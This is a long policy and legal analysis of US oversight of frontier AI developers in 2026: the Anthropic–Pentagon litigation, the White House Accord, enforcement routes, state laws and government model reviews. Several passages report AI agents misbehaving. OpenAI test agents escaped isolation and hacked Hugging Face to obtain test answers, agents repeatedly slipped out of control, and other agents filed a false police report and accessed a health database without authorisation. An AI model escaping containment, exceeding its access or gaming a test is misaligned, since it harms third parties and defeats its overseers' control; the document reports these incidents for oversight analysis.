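Hegseth's threat to Anthropic was explicit, while Altman's conversation with Lutnick may have been ambiguous. Hegseth had power over the company, set a deadline and described the punishment. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Several agencies, including the Treasury, began dropping Claude within days. Formal designations followed in early March. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

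The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled for the company on nearly every claim on 27 August. The statute before her lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because an "adversary" might sabotage a sensitive system. She found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the government was left arguing that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. She also noted that an under secretary had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal determination, to say "we are very close here". Lin held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond first. She permanently blocked the designation but left the department free to choose another vendor, MeriTalk reported.

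The speech in question was Anthropic's public criticism of the government, so Lin did not need to decide whether an AI model is speech. A developer that openly objects to a request and then suffers for it may therefore have a better First Amendment case than one that complies quietly.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court refused to suspend it in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

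On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. For now, Anthropic has defeated the broader measures but lost on the narrower exclusion.

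For a developer deciding whether to refuse a request, how long a court case takes may matter more than who wins it. Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling, while OpenAI's preview lasted 13 days. Refusal did not ruin Anthropic, though. By April, the government was already talking with Anthropic about how to use Mythos, despite having called the company a security risk. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Refusing is probably less risky for a developer whose model the government badly wants.

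### Was the cooperation voluntary?

The administration's case is stronger than its critics tend to admit. EO 14409 requires nothing of developers, and no official is known to have threatened OpenAI. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The danger was also real. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, recounts. Officials who had heard that would have been careless not to ask about a model with similar abilities.

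In early June, David Sacks praised the order's 30-day access period because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases", as quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. Within a month, officials had asked OpenAI for a delay. Sacks then warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. After the Anthropic shutdown, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, had complained of a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab, with "no indication when it might drop or why".

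The thirteen-day delay was short, and a fixed wait of that length would probably do little harm. Chilson's complaint about unpredictability is harder to answer, because a company that could plan a launch around a known review cannot plan around a call from a cabinet secretary two days before. Sacks also has a point about competition. Axios cites two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, holding back GPT-5.6 kept fewer dangerous abilities out of circulation than officials may have hoped.

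Other critics want clearer law, though they disagree about how strict it should be. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, argues that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" after the White House decided not to publish its framework. Altman disliked the idea of the government "picking the customers", though he later praised the process. Congress had not passed a statute. One could set a test and a deadline and allow appeals, but it could also be badly written or soon out of date.

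OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, but that word leaves out too much about the launch. OpenAI accepted limits it did not want while the department asking for more sign-offs was keeping a competitor's model offline. This does not prove unlawful coercion, but few companies would have felt free to refuse.

This kind of pressure also works better on some developers than on others. OpenAI wanted officials' goodwill and expected to need it again for its next model. A developer with no federal customers and little to lose might have released GPT-5.6 anyway, and officials would then have had to find a statute that let them stop the release or else accept it.

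## When a company's safety promise can be enforced

Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It has one page of text and one of signatures. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", in effect conceding that nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it. A safety promise can still become legally enforceable, depending on whom the company made it to and what it said afterwards.

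### The Accord and its deadlines

Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them:

- **Internal controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
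- **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from everybody else and make sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk control in similar layers, but government examiners can inspect those layers and punish a bank if they are weak. The Accord has no examiner, and its reports go to the company's own board. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves.

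The original text had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan lists:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
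| Aim to have its independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates require less than they seem to. A company could meet the second by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee only has to "aim" to meet. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing any of the dates.

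The Accord also doesn't settle who may call themselves an AI auditor. An accountant who audits a listed American company answers to a federal oversight board, but AI auditors have no equivalent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this gap a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them, but the gap is real.

### The 2023 commitments

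In an earlier White House effort, seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments, which Joe Biden announced on 21 July 2023 (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September. The companies promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, protect the model weights, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Biden's officials were already writing an executive order, EO 14110, which in October turned part of the testing promise into a duty to report results.

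Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measured disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would have scored badly. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't tell whether it has been kept. The same will be true of the Accord unless the companies publish something about their audits.

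### Four legal routes

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties, and sometimes people the contract was meant to benefit | A valid contract, a breach and a loss | Money, or occasionally an order to perform |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Only the commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order to stop, then fines for breaching the order |
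| California's Unfair Competition Law | The state attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who have lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | A court order and repayment; in government suits, also up to $2,500 per violation |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors who bought or sold | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Damages or fines |

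The Accord is probably not a contract, because a contract normally requires an exchange and the government does not appear to have given the companies anything in return for their promises. Even if it were a contract, the government would be the obvious party to enforce it, and the administration has told the companies to police themselves.

Members of the public would have trouble enforcing a company's safety promise in court. In Astra USA v. Santa Clara County (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal health department that capped their prices for certain clinics. The county, which ran some of those clinics, said it had been overcharged, but the Supreme Court would not let it sue under agreements it had not signed. The clinics had a much more direct interest in those prices than an ordinary citizen has in OpenAI's internal controls.

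Customers are in a better position because they can negotiate. A hospital that buys a chatbot could copy the Accord's third layer into its purchase contract and require an outside audit every year. If the developer skipped the audit, the hospital could end the contract or sue. It could recover only its own losses, though, and developers' standard terms usually limit how much it can recover.

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anybody, or that anyone lost money. It must show that a claim would matter to a consumer's choice, though it presumes this for claims a company makes expressly in its advertising.

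Facebook's case shows how FTC enforcement can make breaking a voluntary promise expensive. No general federal law required the company to offer its users privacy settings, but it did, and in 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order to stop misleading people. The FTC later found that it had violated the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The 2011 settlement included no fine, which is typical, since the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's usual way of getting money back for consumers.

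Breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive. A developer has not lied if it honestly planned to hire an auditor by 31 December but failed to find one. The legal risk is greater once the developer makes a statement of fact. If it announces in January that an independent auditor is checking its models, and the auditor has not started, the FTC has a much easier case. The companies' announcements about the Accord may therefore matter more in law than the Accord itself.

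The FTC is already looking at what developers say about safety. By 30 September, the day after the signing, it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, Axios reported. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that officials want to compare what the companies told customers with what happened inside the companies. The FTC also plans to make executives testify.

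Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is in an awkward position. He knows what the companies promised, because he is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the 3 December meeting that set the Accord's deadlines, but he belongs to an administration that wants the Accord to look like a success.

**State consumer law.** States have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general accused them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. But OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI,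 Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is the clearest test so far of whether a developer can be held to its safety promises. The suit concerns a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the state's complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta says that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

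Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The case may depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's reports, because publishing the 27 incidents as examples would not have misled anybody, but letting readers think there were no others probably would have.

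OpenAI says that California is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. This is a weak defence to a deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own models. OpenAI's stronger defence is that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so a $2,500 penalty could add up to a significant sum even for OpenAI. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. He is seeking a court order requiring the company to change them as well, which could matter more to a developer than the money.

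**Statements to investors.** Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are already publicly traded, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares. A company that sells shares to the public must publish a registration statement. If it contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who buy those shares can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. In other securities-fraud suits, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

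Companies try to protect themselves by listing what could go wrong. Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite, according to a complaint that four nonprofits filed two days later. Such a warning makes it hard for investors to claim later that nobody mentioned the danger, but it protects the company poorly if the problem has already happened. In 2021 the federal appeals court in San Francisco let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, because the company had warned them about security problems in general terms when it already knew of a serious one. A developer runs the same risk if it warns that its agents "could" escape when some already have.

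A vague safety promise carries less legal risk for a company than a specific one. Judges often dismiss suits over phrases such as "committed to safety" because reasonable investors don't treat them as facts. A suit over a statement such as "An independent auditor reviews our controls every quarter" is harder to dismiss on that ground, because the statement is either true or false.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee its most serious risks. These cases are hard to win because shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by ignoring clear warnings. The Accord's fourth layer could make them a little easier to win. If an auditor tells the board committee in writing that agents keep escaping from test environments, and the committee does nothing, shareholders can use the written warning as evidence of bad faith.

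### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

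Like Bonta, the nonprofits use California's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta accuses OpenAI of sounding too reassuring, whereas Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on alarming statements by the companies' leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and argues that companies that believe this cannot justify continuing. It also lists recent incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

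The complaint calls it unlawful to let AI systems improve themselves, to develop artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, or to deploy systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape control. It also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river.

No company had filed a response by 13 November, but their likely defences are fairly easy to predict.

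The defendants will probably start by arguing that the nonprofits have no right to sue, since private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to show. It let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy. Public Citizen could point to work it has had to do on AI, as long as that work fits its existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit.

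A harder problem is finding a law that the companies have broken. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law only if it violates some other law, and no law bans building superintelligence. The claim about hacking is much stronger, because breaking into computers is a crime. But California's main computer-crime law applies to people who act "knowingly", and the companies will reply that nobody told the agents to break into anything. The nonprofits' best answer is probably that a company that keeps running the same kind of test after several escapes knows well enough what will happen.

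The companies can also argue that a judge shouldn't decide whether the country develops AI. California courts sometimes decline to hear cases under this law that would require them to set complicated economic policy, and freezing five of the world's largest AI developers would be an extreme example. The companies may add that a warning is an opinion about the future, not an admission of wrongdoing, and that punishing candour would teach executives to keep quiet about their worries. I expect that last argument to appeal even to judges who find the warnings frightening.

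A complete freeze therefore seems unlikely. The nonprofits have a better chance of winning a narrower order, such as one requiring stronger isolation when a company tests a model's hacking abilities. If the judge lets the case go ahead, the nonprofits can also demand internal documents, which might be more useful to them than the order.

Chatbot subscribers, by contrast, are suing the same companies, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly and set safety standards together, so they will have to be careful that a standard doesn't look like an agreement between competitors to hold back products.

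### Laws that impose duties directly

Under three laws, officials don't need to find a false promise before acting against a developer, because the laws themselves require developers to do certain things. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The third, the European Union's AI Act, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones.

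| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations in training; the heaviest duties need revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What the developer must do | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and keep technical documentation |
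| Incident reports | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state within 72 hours | To the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must the government get the model before release? | No | No | No |

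None of the three laws makes a developer hand over a model for review before public release (see the last row). The EU comes closest. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, but it uses these powers case by case. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have also agreed to give the AI Office a safety report, normally by the time of release, but Meta refused to sign. In the United States, CAISI's testing agreements remain voluntary.

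SB 53 comes closest to making a safety promise enforceable in itself. A large developer must write and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If the developer promises outside testing before each release and skips the test, the attorney general can sue without showing that any customer was misled. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to check them.

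This approach is weak because the company writes its own promise. It can choose vague wording, or change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A strict framework also exposes a developer to more legal risk than a loose one, which discourages developers from writing strict ones. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislature also weakened the bill after industry lobbying.

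A model can advance the frontier without reaching SB 53's compute threshold, and its developer then doesn't have to produce a release report. EO 14110's threshold had the same weakness. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models.

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known so far. According to Xinhua, Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on the older consumer and nuisance laws. SB 53's definitions may explain why. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was physically hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. A model that deceives its own developer can also count, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether 700 agents cheating on a cybersecurity test meet that standard.

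The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One likely reason is that the Act's duties mostly concern models on the EU market, and some of these agents escaped during internal tests.

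New York's law can't have been enforced yet. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

### Why an executive order cannot repeal a state law

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Attorney General to set up a group to challenge them in court, the Commerce Secretary to list the most burdensome ones, and officials to look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. Like EO 14409, the order gives instructions only to federal officials.

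Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president's instruction is not federal law on its own. For example, when an international court ruled that the United States should reconsider the convictions of some Mexican prisoners, George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with it in Medellín v. Texas (2008) because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Bush the power to override the state's criminal procedure. To cancel SB 53, Trump needs an act of Congress or a judge who finds that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

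Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. When supporters tried to add a ban to a defence bill that autumn, 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and the final bill left it out. Trump signed his order soon afterwards. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state laws, but Congress had not enacted it by July, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

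The order has achieved little against the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order, and SB 53 is still in force. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may have discouraged other states from passing laws, but this effect is hard to measure because some bills may never have been introduced.

### Bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, the day of the Accord, a bill for mandatory safety reviews stalled in the Senate. This suited the companies, which left the White House with a voluntary arrangement and no prospect of an immediate compulsory one.

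The best-known proposal for compulsory review is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Neither EO 14409 nor any of the three laws above imposes an enforceable duty of this kind.

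A House discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), takes a milder approach. It is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed EO 14409, and has sections on CAISI, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Those subjects overlap a good deal with the Accord's.

When the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, any bill that has not passed will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will be friendlier, since Democrats won control in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, according to Swenson. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need votes from Republicans such as Hawley. They will also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

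Trump has not ruled out legislation. The Accord's text allows that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and the White House was considering binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A law requiring the Accord's audits would be the easiest for him to sign, since the six companies have already agreed to them. He might ask for something in return, most obviously a ban on state laws like SB 53, which many Democrats would refuse. A law letting an agency hold back a model until it passed a test would be harder to enact. Trump disclaimed that kind of power in EO 14409, though his officials came close to using it against Anthropic ten days later.

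## Preparing the engagement: coverage, agreements and access

A review starts only when a developer agrees to one by signing a testing agreement with CAISI, using the voluntary framework under EO 14409, or doing both. The framework is harder to prepare for because the White House has not published it.

### What is known of the framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their deadline of 1 August 2026, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. It isn't clear whether this text was final. A White House official had called it final the day before, but *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes the text for the meeting as a draft.

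People briefed on the meeting gave Axios the fullest account of what the framework contains:

- It applies to closed-source models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and adds that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
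- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not one agency.
- Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

There is no official list of the companies that have joined. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported two days after the meeting that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House had announced no agreements. Both reports could be right if the companies agreed verbally but signed nothing. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants, though that could mean only that they took part in the talks. OpenAI has been the most explicit, saying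 in the week Trump signed the order that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

Officials could publish the framework, because Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A White House official replied that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the text (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, and no text appears to have come out since.

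### Finding out whether the model is covered

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. Officials use a classified benchmark, a set of tasks that measures how good a model is at hacking. In a typical public benchmark of this kind, a model might have to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

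Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "a significant institutional choice" to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. The choice makes some sense because the NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects military ones, so its staff know which AI skills to worry about. Keeping the test tasks secret is also useful, since developers could train a model to do well or badly on tasks they had seen, but it means a developer that disagrees with the result can't check the scoring.

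Under the White House text, officials are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". On a narrow reading, "such assessments" covers a model's own results but not the threshold. Axios reads the phrase more broadly and thinks officials may share the threshold too. On either reading, officials decide how much a developer learns, which might be only a yes or no, or a score with an explanation. Employees with security clearances could probably learn more than their colleagues, but might then be unable to tell the engineers who have to act on it.

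A developer can still make a decent guess about whether its model is covered by running public hacking tests on it and comparing the results with those of Anthropic's Mythos. In June, an administration official named Mythos's level as the point at which a model has to go through the government. If a new model beats Mythos on most of these tests, its developer should assume that it is covered. A model that does far worse is probably not covered, but many models will fall in between. The threshold may also move, because officials have to "develop and maintain" the process.

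The framework's reported definition also doesn't match the one in Trump's order, which concerns only cyber ability and doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones. A small, closed model that is excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at everything else could pass the NSA's threshold, but it's unclear whether it would count as "state-of-the-art" under the framework. An open model as good at hacking as Mythos would fit the order's definition but fall outside the framework. Officials may review only models that meet both definitions, but nobody has said so publicly.

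Leaving out open models is the strangest part of the framework, since a developer can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan also notes that the exclusion applies to the Chinese open models that most worry US officials, although Alibaba and DeepSeek were never likely to give the NSA early access. The reported wording protects open models only after their release, so officials might still be able to ask to see one beforehand.

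Companies want an early answer so that they can plan. But a model can get much better at hacking late in its training, so an answer about a half-trained version may not hold for the finished one. A careful developer would ask early and again when training is finished. It would also want a reply date in writing, because the order doesn't set one.

### Signing an agreement

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They also agreed to joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally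 binding, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the older partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". The agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Within a week, a page detailing the new agreements disappeared from a government website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carries a Reuters report, says the link later led to CAISI's own site and that officials did not immediately explain.

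*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House urged Meta in June to submit its models too. Meta attended the August meeting and signed the Accord in September, but neither step created a testing agreement with CAISI, and it is unclear whether Meta has signed one.

NIST's two announcements contain nothing on confidentiality, intellectual property or staff vetting. EO 14409 does list subjects that the terms of government access under the framework must cover.

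| Subject | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The framework must include confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements; reports describe secure storage and access logs | The wording, how long it lasts, and which allies may see a model |
| Intellectual property | The framework must protect it and restrict how officials use it | Who owns the tools and findings that come out of joint research |
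| Staff vetting | The framework must deal with insider risk | Which clearances testers need, and whether they may later join a competitor |
| Use of results | CAISI's agreements support information-sharing and voluntary improvements to products | Whether CAISI may pass results to officials who regulate the developer |

Existing law gives a company some protection for its confidential information. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses this information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. But these laws mostly protect against leaks to outsiders, and do much less to stop one part of the government from sharing the information with another.

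The last row of the table is therefore the main concern. CAISI belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which says it based the June export-control directive against Anthropic on the government's own evaluation. A developer about to hand over a model without its safeguards will want to know whether a bad result could lead to a licence requirement. CAISI can hardly promise to keep news of an emergency from the rest of the department, but it could promise to tell the developer first and give it a few days to reply, which would be more than Anthropic got.

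CAISI may not publish the results for now. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The companies can publish instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described security improvements they made after working with CAISI, according to NIST.

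It is also unclear who may use a model during the review. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" in those 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment (a company's use of an unreleased model for its own work), which most earlier proposals for AI rules have not addressed. But "employees" could equally mean government employees, and that reading fits the order better because its insider-risk requirement is a condition on the government's access. The developer needs to settle this before it signs, because engineers who can't use their own model for a month can't repair it during that time.

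### Choosing the form of access

"Access" can mean anything from a login to a copy of the model. The four main forms differ in what testers can learn and how much damage a mistake could do.

| Form of access | What testers can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | What a customer, or an attacker posing as one, can get the model to do | Refusals hide abilities, so testers underrate the model |
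| A version with safeguards reduced | What the model can do for somebody who gets past the safeguards | A stolen login gives an attacker the unprotected model, or the model does harm during a test |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what has already gone wrong | Trade secrets leak, or candid notes reach another regulator |
| The weights | How easily further training removes the safeguards, and what happens inside the model as it works | A thief who copies the weights has the model for good |

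With the first two forms, the model usually runs on the developer's servers. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off a stolen login, but it can also see what the testers type. The NSA will not want to send classified hacking tasks to a private company's computers. A classified benchmark therefore needs a secure environment, either a copy of the weights on government machines or isolated servers run by people with clearances. The reports of high-security storage also suggest such an environment, although they don't specify who would own the machines.

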